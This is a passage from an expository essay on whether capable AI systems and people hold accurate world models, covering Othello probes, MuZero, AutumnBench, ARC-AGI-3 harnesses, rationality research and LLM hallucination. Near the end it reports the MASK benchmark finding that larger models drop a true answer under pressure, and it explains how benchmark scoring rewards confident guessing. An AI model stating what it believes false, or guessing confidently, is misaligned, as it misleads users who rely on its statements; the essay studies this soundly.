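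Many of the errors involved pairs of different boards with the same legal moves. The transformer's $D$ was 0.46 for these pairs and 0.63 for pairs whose legal moves differed. When the researchers retrained a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the reconstructed board still had the correct set of legal moves. The network had recovered as much of the board as its original task required. The researchers cite the "bag of heuristics" analysis as support for this interpretation.

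Yet the transformer's training on Othello did help with new questions about the board. After further training, it correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer with no earlier training on the game. It also did better at comparing the halves of the board (96.5% against 85.5%) and judging the edges (99.6% against 96.7%). This fits with the results of the earlier probes and interventions. The information about the board is available and a network can learn to use it, but it doesn't reliably do so with only 100 examples of an arbitrary new task.

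### A planner that learns only what matters for reward

MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2019, makes the gap between useful and accurate prediction part of its design. It matched the best programs at Go, chess and shogi and did extremely well at Atari video games by planning with a model that it learned itself. The model turns an observation into an internal state $z$. Given an action $a$, it then calculates the next internal state and the reward $u$:

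$$(z', u) = g(z, a)$$

From each internal state, the program also predicts a value (the total reward to come) and a policy. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and policies with targets from real play and search. It never compares $z'$ with the next screen or board, so two situations can share an internal state if they lead to the same rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this approach "a task-relevant misspecification".

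A model is value-equivalent if it gives the right values for a certain set of policies, even if it gets other things wrong. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a model that minimises a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises the error in value for the policy that collected the data. But planning requires the values of actions the planner doesn't usually take.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how accurately MuZero's learned model predicts rewards, using 80 agents trained on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for various policies with the rewards those policies would earn in the real task. The model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and its errors grew as the policy became less like MuZero's own. This limits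 how much MuZero can improve its policy by planning.

MuZero avoids much of the damage because its search favours actions that its learned policy already rates highly, and its model predicts these best. Planning improved the agents' play in all three tasks. The study by He and colleagues used small, fully visible games without chance, so larger versions of MuZero may behave differently. Still, MuZero is a real agent that performs well with a model that is inaccurate away from its usual path, as AIXI's can be under a dogmatic prior. The cause is different, though. MuZero's model is wrong about other policies because it had little training data on them.

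### Do newer and larger models still fail?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, argued in a 2025 essay that generative AI fails to build robust models of the world. He pointed out that language models can recite the rules of chess and then make an illegal move. In his view, a system needs to keep and update an explicit record of what is happening, as traditional software does and language models do not.

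Those who disagree cite the internal encodings. Besides the work on games, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes could read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from the activity of Llama-2 language models. This shows that a model trained on text can contain something like an atlas and a timeline. It doesn't show that the model keeps track of a changing situation, which is what Marcus's chess example is about. (Nor does it settle how many of a model's factual beliefs are false.)

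The evidence from Othello and Manhattan rules out the strong claim that predictive training never produces a world model, because changing the encoding changes the network's behaviour in the right way. The evidence fits much better with the claim that such models are not robust. Even the taxi network with the best map lost track of its position on long rides, and the one trained on shortest paths had hardly any map. Beckmann and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Lepori and co-authors, which found that language models can form a representation from the text in their context and then fail to use it when a task requires it.

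There are fewer direct tests of large language models. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 seating puzzles, and it solved all of them when the clues fixed every seat. But it scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated two sets of clues alike when both left the same arrangements open. The later inductive bias probe study gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of planets in five solar systems, with ten force values for each, and asked for the missing values. The prompt did not say that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, though the experiment was small and all three models have since been replaced.

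In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) gave five language models descriptions of nine simple games and asked for a formal world model of each, with its players, states, actions and probabilities. Of the 135 results, 134 passed an automatic consistency check, but only 28 had exactly the same structure as the researchers' version. Average agreement was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the most common fault was extra structure. Newer models had no clear advantage. In 27 attempts each, Claude Opus 5 produced one exact match, GPT-5.6 Sol eight, and the older Llama 3.3 70B nine.

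These numbers probably overstate the failure. Two people can describe the same game correctly at different levels of detail, and the comparison counts the difference as a mismatch. The models also took this test with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. And a model that writes a bad formal description might still track the game well when it plays, or write a good description and track the game badly. The study does show that a world model can be internally consistent and ready to run while describing a somewhat different game, a fault that no consistency check could reveal.

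So the older failures persist in part. The shortest-path taxi network's internals appear to represent the streets as poorly as its routes suggested, whereas the random-walk network does represent them well. None of these 2026 studies repeats the orbital test on a current frontier model. The taxi networks also could not have discovered a newly closed street by driving up to it, because their training was over, but an agent that learns by exploring can look for the evidence its model lacks.

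## Can capable AI systems learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment?

An agent can know a great deal about one place and still be unable to learn about another. A language model's correct answer to a question about geography or the rules of chess is evidence of accurate knowledge but not of adaptation, so it counts for little under Chollet's definition of intelligence. A puzzle with a new rule is a better test, but a printed puzzle supplies all the evidence the solver needs. In an unfamiliar building, the warehouse robot would have to choose what to try, notice the result and correct its model.

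Researchers now test this by putting AI systems into small artificial worlds without telling them the rules. Here, ability means solving problems across many such worlds, and accuracy mostly means how accurate a system's world model is.

### Exploring a grid world without a goal

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutumnBench, a set of 43 such worlds. Each is a grid, usually 16 by 16 cells, with coloured objects that follow hidden rules. Some resemble arcade games, and others simulate growing plants or a sandcastle. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results by chance. The player can press four arrow keys, click on a cell, wait, or reset the world to its starting state. Exploration has no reward and no set limit. The player knows which type of test will follow, but not the details.

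There are three types of test. In masked-frame prediction, the player watches a recorded sequence with part of the grid hidden and picks the hidden contents from six options. In change detection, one rule changes during play, and the player has to identify the moment it changed. A late answer earns partial credit and an early one earns nothing. In planning, the player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement without resets.

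| Model | Masked frames | Change detection | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (added later) | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% | 39.9% |

Warrier and colleagues also recruited 517 people online, and 20 of them attempted each problem. Because some participants made much more effort than others, the researchers used the 80th percentile of the 20 scores on each problem to represent an engaged person. By this measure, people scored 90.2% overall and did better than the five original models on all three types of test.

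The composite overstates how well people performed. Planning is scored all or nothing, so about five successes in twenty are enough to give the composite a full score. A problem can therefore count as solved even if most participants failed it, whereas each model had only one attempt.

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was much better at planning and at predicting hidden cells than the first five models, which date from 2025. But it was no better than o3 at noticing that a rule had changed, which the warehouse robot must do when its map goes out of date.

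A player can get a high planning score without learning the rules. Given 1,000 steps, a program that acted at random reached the goal 40% of the time on average, more often than any of the 2025 models. The models probably took far fewer steps, so this doesn't mean they did worse than chance.

Mathematics scores predicted these results poorly. Qwen3 scored 91.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, which placed it second of the six models, but it came last on AutumnBench. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.26, compared with 0.89 between AutumnBench and a benchmark of software repairs. Six models are too few to make either correlation reliable.

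Warrier and colleagues also ranked the original models by cost per problem. Scores rose with cost in 25 worlds but not in the other 18, which they interpret as a sign of limits that more computation can't overcome. The ranking is weak evidence about processing capacity because it compares five different models, not one model with increasing amounts of computation. The 18 worlds also tend to be very easy or very hard, which leaves little room for scores to differ between models.

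### Why did the models learn less than people?

Part of Warrier and colleagues' explanation is that the models explored badly. Resets and waiting each made up about an eighth of people's actions, but together they made up less than 7% of any model's. Claude Sonnet 4 never reset 31 of the 43 environments. When people reset, they often repeated most of what they had just done, as an experimenter does when changing one thing at a time. The overlap between actions before and after a reset averaged 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models, where 1 means identical sequences.

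Claude Sonnet 4's notes from one world show what a player can miss by never waiting. A blue cell moved left when the model pressed the right arrow. After more presses, the model concluded that the left key moved the cell right and the other three keys moved it left. In a later test, the cell moved while nobody was pressing anything. It had probably been moving by itself all along, and the model would have seen this if it had waited a few steps.

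The models' failure to update their beliefs is the other part of the explanation. They tended to keep using a rule they had learned even when they recognised that something in the test contradicted it.

Both explanations are plausible but unproven. Warrier and colleagues call the role of resets a conjecture and say that only an experiment that intervenes could establish it. While exploring, people triggered an average of 92.5% of each world's rules, and the models triggered between 69% and 83%. Most models did better in worlds where they had triggered more rules. But they scored below 30% overall even though they had triggered most of the rules, so poor coverage can't fully explain their low scores.

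### A false model, or an accurate model badly used?

A low score on these tests doesn't show whether a system learned the wrong rules or used the right ones badly. Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had each world's actual code, and therefore a perfect world model. It still scored well below people on all three types of test. Its methods were crude; when planning, for example, it searched at most ten steps ahead. An agent can therefore have an accurate world model but lack the problem-solving ability to benefit from it.

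Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove that watching an agent fail can't always separate the two causes. Let $J^*$ be the highest reward that any agent could earn, $J(\hat\pi)$ the reward the agent earns by planning with its learned model, and $J(\pi^\circ)$ the reward the same planner would earn with the true model. The loss then has two parts:

$$J^* - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J^* - J(\pi^\circ)\big] + \big[J(\pi^\circ) - J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

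The first bracket is the loss due to the planner and the second is the loss due to the model. Suppose the warehouse robot always drives down aisle 3, which takes ten seconds longer than the best route. The loss is due to the map if the planner would have found the best route with a correct map, and to the planner if the best route needs a manoeuvre that the planner never considers. As long as the robot stays in aisle 3, its records can look the same whether the loss comes from the map, the planner or any mixture of the two. An observer's best estimate is five seconds for each, which could be wrong by up to five seconds. As with the dogmatic AIXI, any errors in the map may concern only routes the robot hasn't tried.

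Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to follow a world model's recommendations only when the predicted gain is larger than a bound on the error, and otherwise to collect more evidence. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, using three benchmarks of software tool use. Its average success rate was 63% without a world model. The rate fell to 51% when it always followed the learned world model, which was sometimes inaccurate, and rose to 92% when it followed only the recommendations that passed the check.

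### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether players can discover both the rules and the goal of a game without instructions. It continues the series that began with Chollet's puzzles. Each game takes place on a coloured grid, which the player changes with key presses or clicks. Later levels add new rules or combine old ones. The foundation keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can memorise them (ARC Prize, 2026).

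ARC Prize scores a system by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number people needed. A system that wins by trying everything therefore scores lower than one that quickly works out the rule, and a score of 50% doesn't mean that a system finished half the games.

At ARC-AGI-3's release in March, untrained people had solved all 135 games and no frontier model had reached 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The best score in the April revision of ARC Prize's technical report was 0.50%, but scores then rose quickly.

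| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's official harness | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's official harness | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's official harness | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Astra wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and developed its own shorthand for them. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on AutumnBench so far, also had the highest ARC-AGI-3 score in March, at 0.5%. Its AutumnBench score is therefore a poor guide to what the strongest systems could do by September.

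ARC-AGI-3 may also be easier than AutumnBench in one respect, because many of its rules can be learned from changes the player sees immediately, while some AutumnBench worlds have hidden states or depend on chance. Astra's result is strong evidence that a current system can learn the rules of unfamiliar games on small grids, but a warehouse has far more details that could matter, and many of them are out of sight.

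### Does the improvement belong to the model or to the system?

Astra's two scores differ by 37 points because of the harness, the software that manages what the model remembers between moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its previous work.

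The dispute began in July with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings did much the same as the Adapter. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons need a standard approach without settings specific to one provider.

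More thinking at each move did not make up for the lost reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. When both harnesses led to a solution, the Adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) examines Astra's play on the 25 public games. Astra finished 12 games in the Standard harness and all 25 in the Adapter. In the Standard harness, it correctly recognised 221 rules but later drifted away from 55 of them. In the Adapter, it correctly recognised 132 and drifted away from only 4. This suggests that Astra often worked out the rules in the Standard harness and then lost them. But the Adapter runs left less reasoning on public record, so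 some drift in those runs may have gone unnoticed.

Both of Astra's scores reflect the model and its harness together, since even the Standard harness affects what the model can remember. The Adapter's documented functions include preserving and condensing earlier work but not explaining the games, so the model presumably learned the rules by reasoning about what it saw. Letting a model keep that reasoning also makes the comparison with people fairer, because a human player doesn't forget every thought between moves.

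Some other harnesses supply more of the method for working out a game's rules. Schema has the model build a program that simulates the game, and OPINE-World organises hypothesis testing and checks models of the game against earlier moves. When a system succeeds this way, the harness's designers deserve some of the credit for the method.

Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, distinguish having a memory store from using it well. An agent may have plenty of storage and still fail to reconcile a new fact with an old one. They propose scoring memory use separately from task success but have not yet run the experiments.

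### What people and AI systems say while they learn

The October 2026 study by Liu and colleagues also offers a rare record of how people learn such games. Participants recruited online said all their thoughts aloud as they played, and a reminder appeared after about ten seconds of silence. The published data cover 144 completed games by 64 people. The researchers compared this human play with 250 public AI runs on the same games, including 150 runs that used one of several harnesses. The most direct comparisons used the 119 successful runs with the VISTA, Schema and OPINE-World harnesses.

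People often had only a rough idea of a rule, but it was accurate enough for the task. In half of their games (72 of 144), they gave at least one qualitative description of how something worked, without all the conditions, timings or amounts. Such descriptions appeared in only 14.3% of the successful AI runs (17 of 119). In one game, a player said that an enemy followed the player's path, and planned to lead it on a detour without working out how far behind it would be. In the same game, an AI system recorded an enemy's patrol route as a list of five row coordinates with a period of eight moves.

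In the records, people accepted a false conclusion about a rule 15 times and later corrected 11 of these errors (73%). The AI systems did so 593 times and corrected 451 (76%). The correction rates are almost the same, but with only 15 human errors, the true rate for people could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 92%.

The difference in the number of errors is harder to interpret. People drew about one false conclusion in every ten games, and the AI systems drew about five in every run. Liu and colleagues point out that AI systems write their beliefs down in notes and code, where mistakes are easy to find, while people don't say everything they think. People also said more often that they didn't understand something and had no explanation (79 times, compared with 29 for the AI systems), and such statements don't count as false conclusions.

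In games they went on to win, the AI systems drew 142 false conclusions with no recorded correction. Some of these beliefs may have changed without the change being recorded. If the rest persisted, a system can win an unfamiliar game while still being wrong about some of its rules, presumably because the errors didn't affect the outcome.

The researchers' selection of games limits what one can conclude. The human data include only completed games, so they can't show how often people fail, or how often a false belief is the reason. Anyone who failed the practice game didn't enter the study, and anyone who gave up on a game didn't get the next one. The VISTA runs were also chosen because they succeeded. The AI systems differed in their models, budgets and amounts of visible reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling, and its labels were mostly correct in spot checks, including 97 of 100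 for rule recognition.

The data therefore describe how successful players talk and act. They don't show that people learn better, or that adding a harness caused any particular difference. Even the finding that people explore without a hypothesis more often than AI systems do is uncertain. Such exploration made up 40.6% of people's information-seeking actions and 10.7% of the AI systems', but another 35.5% of the AI systems' actions combined several kinds of inquiry and may have included it.

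### Keeping track of a changing world

An agent that has learned the rules of an environment must still keep track of its current state. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this by having them run a simulated world. A story arrives in instalments, and the model has to update an explicit record of the world to reflect each event. In one example, a courier brings a card to a gate and a guard uses it to open the gate. If the model opens the gate without recording that the courier handed over the card, the final state looks right but the recorded history is wrong.

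On the nine stories that all eight models attempted, they completed 69% to 81% of the required items but got only 51% to 74% of the relations between events right. They did worst on causal relations. Their average pass rate on causal checks fell from 68% when the researchers supplied all the objects and rules to 36% when the models were given only a map and had to build the rest. A language model judged which events had taken place, so its mistakes may have affected some of the scores.

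A second set of tasks asks the models to predict how a world will change. Chen and colleagues score the predictions by the F1 measure,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of predicted changes that are correct and $R$ is the share of actual changes that the model predicted. If a model predicts ten changes, six of them correctly, and the world undergoes fifteen, then $P$ is 0.6, $R$ is 0.4 and $F_1$ is 0.48.

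The models scored between 0.24 and 0.72 when they had the explicit rules of a world, but only between 0.03 and 0.15 when they had just descriptions in words. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the text of the rules and have not mastered the world's dynamics. But a description in words may leave out the numbers needed for an exact prediction. A model that knows only that a stove burns fuel can't work out how much it burns per hour. The models did better at predicting which rules would apply (0.28 to 0.50), which depends less on exact values.

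The models predicted much more accurately when they saw the real result of each action before predicting the next. Without this feedback, average accuracy under the verbal descriptions fell from 0.27 to 0.04 as the predictions reached further ahead, but with it, accuracy fell only from 0.43 to 0.39. Regular observation can therefore keep a model's picture of the present fairly accurate even when its world model is poor. It doesn't help a model predict the distant future, and no model scored above 0.23 when predicting the state 48 time units ahead.

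Changing the harness made almost no difference here. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash completed 74.4% of the required items in one harness and 74.7% in another. Chen and colleagues infer from this that the differences between models reflect the models themselves. Testing one model in two harnesses can't establish that in general, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a clear counterexample. How much a harness matters may depend on what it changes. Replacing the tools may matter little if the model can still see what it has already done.

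The eight models did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and several were small, fast versions. Five attempted only the nine stories, which the researchers had chosen because they best distinguished between the first three models. The low scores are good evidence that many models in use in 2026 lose track of causes in a changing world, but they don't show whether the strongest models do.

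## Do more capable people and models hold more accurate beliefs?

If computational ability tends to come with accuracy, people who are better at solving problems should hold fewer false beliefs, and stronger language models should make fewer false statements. Both predictions are about correlation. A correlation $r$ runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two scores have no linear relationship. The human studies usually measure ability with an intelligence test, which comes closest to measuring general problem-solving ability but covers only a narrow range of problems. The measures of accuracy here mostly cover particular facts, and only occasionally how one thing affects another.

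### Intelligence without rationality

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has argued since the 1990s that intelligence and good judgment are different things. In *How to Think Rationally about World Problems*, Stanovich (2018) distinguishes instrumental rationality, which is choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, from epistemic rationality, which is how well one's beliefs fit the world. He holds that intelligence tests measure neither, and he coined the word "dysrationalia" for an inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence.

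*Rational and Irrational Thought*, in *Scientific American*, traces dysrationalia to two causes, one of which is that people don't use the capacity they have. In one puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, who is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80% of people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. But if she is, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her, so the answer is yes. Most people can work through both cases when "cannot be determined" is not among the options. People with high IQs are only slightly more likely to do so unprompted.

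The other cause is missing or false knowledge. In one problem, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it never misses a case but gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. When asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have the disease, people most often say 95%. The answer is about 2%, because in a group of 1,000 the test would pick out the one sick person and about 50 healthy ones. Someone with an excellent memory will still get this wrong if nobody has taught them to consider how rare the disease is. Some of what people learn also does harm, and *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) gives astrology as an example.

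Stanovich borrows a thought experiment from the psychologist Jonathan Baron to argue that more processing capacity might change little. In it, everyone takes a harmless pill and wakes up able to hold one more item in working memory. Stanovich expects that people would still use useless medical treatments and misjudge risks as they did before, only faster. This prediction is an intuition, but correlations can test part of it.

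### How strong is the correlation in people?

Stanovich and West report correlations of about 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and various tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. Myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence from one's own point of view, was nearly independent of intelligence among university students.

To see what such numbers mean, suppose that both scores follow a bell curve. The share of people with above-average intelligence who are below average in rational thinking is then

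$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

With no correlation this is 50%, and with a correlation of 0.30 it is still 40%. Clever people who reason badly would be common.

The true correlation between intelligence and rational thinking is probably higher than the measured one, because tests of rational thinking are unreliable and random error in a test weakens its correlation with anything else. *"Dysrationalia" Among University Students* (Erceg, Galić and Bubić, 2019) found a correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and scores on a battery of reasoning tasks in 159 Croatian students. The battery's reliability was only 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing 0.43 by the square root of 0.59, the standard correction, gives about 0.56. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) tested 331 people and found a correlation of 0.54,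 using a statistical model that separates the ability behind several tests from the error in each. At that correlation, 32% of people with above-average intelligence would be below average in rationality.

Some critics think rationality and cognitive ability are even less distinct than this. *Overemphasized "g"* asks researchers to show that their measures of bias are reliable before treating rationality as separate. According to a forum post, *Study suggests that "rationality" can be used to measure one's cognitive ability*, a twin study by Timothy Bates concluded that the two are not distinct abilities.

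People can also reason well about puzzles and still hold false beliefs. Erceg and colleagues asked students about topics such as luck, astrology and prophetic dreams, and found a correlation of −0.04 between intelligence and unfounded belief. With 159 students, the true value could plausibly lie between −0.19 and 0.12. The correlation between rational thinking and unfounded belief was −0.18, which falls inside that range, so the study is weak evidence that rational thinking protects against unfounded belief and intelligence doesn't. Most of the students were also intelligent and sceptical, and a correlation is hard to detect in a group that varies so little. The best predictor of unfounded belief was how much students trusted their intuition, with a correlation of 0.35.

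### Does ability help only those who want to be right?

A person might be able to see through a false belief but not want to. In *Epistemic Rationality*, Ståhl and van Prooijen tested this in two online surveys of American adults. They asked how much people cared about basing their beliefs on logic and evidence, and how strongly they believed in conspiracy theories and paranormal phenomena.

The first survey, of 343 people, measured ability with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Among people who cared a great deal about evidence, scoring one standard deviation higher on the puzzles was associated with paranormal belief 0.72 points lower on a seven-point scale. Among those who cared little, the difference was 0.16 points, too small to distinguish from zero. For belief in conspiracy theories, the differences were 0.57 and 0.11. A general tendency to see conspiracies was strongest among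 people who valued evidence but did badly on the puzzles.

The second survey, of 322 people, added tests of numeracy and vocabulary. Higher cognitive ability again went with weaker paranormal belief only among people who valued evidence, but it went with weaker conspiracy belief in both groups. The effect on conspiracy belief was larger among those who valued evidence (0.38 points against 0.16), though the evidence for that difference fell short of the usual threshold. The claim that ability helps only people who are motivated to be rational therefore fits paranormal belief better than conspiracy belief. Erceg and colleagues found no similar interaction between intelligence and thinking style, but they measured a preference for hard thinking, which is not the same as caring whether one's beliefs are true.

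Ståhl and van Prooijen also describe a study of more than 100,000 letters that two American newspapers published between 1890 and 2010. Conspiracy theories did not become more or less common in the letters, although intelligence test scores rose considerably during the twentieth century. Ability can even help people defend a mistake. Dan Kahan and others found that people who were good with numbers were especially prone to misread data that conflicted with their politics, though other researchers have disputed whether the result replicates.

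### Who decides which beliefs are irrational?

In the early 1990s, Stanovich pointed to a survey of Canadian members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. It found that 44% believed in astrology, 51% in biorhythms and 56% in visitors from other planets. The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that nobody had conclusively proved any of these beliefs false. He worried that researchers would call people dysrational simply for disagreeing with them.

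Stanovich replied that the term applies to how people arrive at a belief, not what they believe. Someone who has carefully weighed the evidence for alien visitors is not dysrational, whatever they conclude. This answers the worry about prejudice, but it separates epistemic rationality from accuracy. A doctor who tells a patient with a positive test that the chance of disease is 2% has reasoned correctly, but the patient may still be the one in 51 who is ill. Stanovich's own definitions differ on this point. His definition with West requires beliefs to be commensurate with the available evidence, while his 2018 definition also requires them to be true. Even an ideal reasoner can't always meet the second standard, as in the example of the robot that could only weigh its crates of paint.

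The questionnaires on unfounded belief have the opposite bias. They record what people believe but not how they came to believe it, so Sternberg's objection applies to them as tests of rationality. The objection matters less when the question is whether capable people are right about the world, provided that the researchers are right that beliefs such as astrology are false.

Stanovich and Baron also disagree about what the word "intelligence" should cover. In *Assessing Cognitive Abilities*, Stanovich (2014) criticises Sternberg and others for stretching it to include practical and social skills, and wants to keep it for what the tests measure. In *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, Baron counts open-mindedness and perseverance as parts of intelligence if they help people reach their goals. On his definition, many of Stanovich's clever but irrational people would be less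 intelligent than their test scores suggest.

### Accuracy, hallucination and calibration in language models

A language model's factual accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. A hallucination is a false statement that the model confidently presents as fact. Two models with the same accuracy may hallucinate at very different rates, because one may decline to answer questions that the other gets wrong. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

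Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. The first gets 80 right and attaches a confidence of 99% to every answer. The second gets only 48 right. It gives 40 answers with 90% confidence, of which 36 are right, and 60 answers with 20% confidence, of which 12 are right. A common measure of calibration error groups the answers by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{share right in } b - \text{confidence in } b\,\big|$$

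Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. The first model has an error of $|0.80 - 0.99| = 0.19$ and the second an error of zero, so the more accurate model is worse calibrated. Someone who relies only on answers with at least 90% confidence will accept 20 false answers in 100 from the first model and 4 in 40 from the second.

However, a model can be perfectly calibrated and still get almost every question wrong. This would be true of a model that got one question in 100 right and always gave a confidence of 1%.

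### Which of the three improves with general ability?

Accuracy on factual questions rises fairly reliably with model size. OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, contains 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. GPT-4o answered 38% of them correctly, and the smaller GPT-4o mini answered 9% correctly. The larger model was also better calibrated, although every model tested was overconfident.

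Hallucination is much less closely related to ability. OpenAI published these results in 2025 for SimpleQA and for PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% |
| PersonQA | o3 (newer) | 59% | 33% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 thinking mini (newer) | 22% | 26% |

The system card for o3 attributes the first result to the model making more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones. In the second comparison, the newer model answered slightly fewer questions correctly but made about a third as many false statements, because it declined to answer 52% of the questions. A newer and generally stronger model can therefore make either more or fewer false statements than an older one. GPT-5's system card reports that, with web search on, the share of factual claims containing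 errors was 65% lower than for o3.

The Omniscience index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, scores models on 6,000 questions. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly, the highest share at the time. But when it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining. Artificial Analysis found that larger models tended to answer more questions correctly without hallucinating less.

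OpenAI and Artificial Analysis calculate hallucination rates differently, so comparing their figures can be misleading. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions, while Artificial Analysis divides them by the questions the model didn't answer correctly. On SimpleQA, o4-mini's rate is 75% by OpenAI's method and 99% by Artificial Analysis's.

A false statement also doesn't always come from a false representation. In the MASK benchmark (Ren and co-authors, 2025), a model first answers a neutral question, without pressure. It then responds in a situation that rewards saying something else, such as playing a company's publicist. Accuracy is whether the neutral answer is true, and honesty is whether the model keeps to that answer under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. If the benchmark had recorded only the statements made under pressure, some of this dishonesty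 would have looked like ignorance.

Calibration can get worse while ability stays much the same. In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the model's calibration error on a sample of multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 after its initial training on text to 0.074 after further training to make it a useful assistant. The figures show that the three measures do not always improve together. Developers have since replaced all the models in this comparison, so the figures do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 score.

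### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and co-authors offer an explanation of why false statements persist as models improve. It begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and co-authors prove that, under certain conditions, a model's error rate on such facts after this stage will be at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should give false dates for at least about 20% of birthdays. This is because when many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

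A model could still decline to answer these questions, but the second half of the argument is that most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with probability $p$ of guessing correctly earns $p$ points on average by guessing and zero by declining. On 100 questions where its chance is one in ten, a model that guesses scores about 10 points and makes about 90 false statements, while a model that declines scores zero. Developers who select models by such scores will favour the one that guesses.

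Kalai and co-authors propose to announce a confidence threshold $t$ with each question and to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The average score from answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. The Omniscience index subtracts one point, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The proposal is to change the scoring of mainstream benchmarks, since a few special tests for hallucination can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

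The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from benchmark scoring. Developers may also discourage refusals because customers dislike them. GPT-5 thinking mini gave fewer wrong answers than o4-mini while knowing almost the same amount, which at least shows that a model's readiness to guess can change without a change in what it knows. New scoring would make a model more cautious but not better informed, and it would work only if the model could estimate its chance of being right.

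### How far the comparison with people goes

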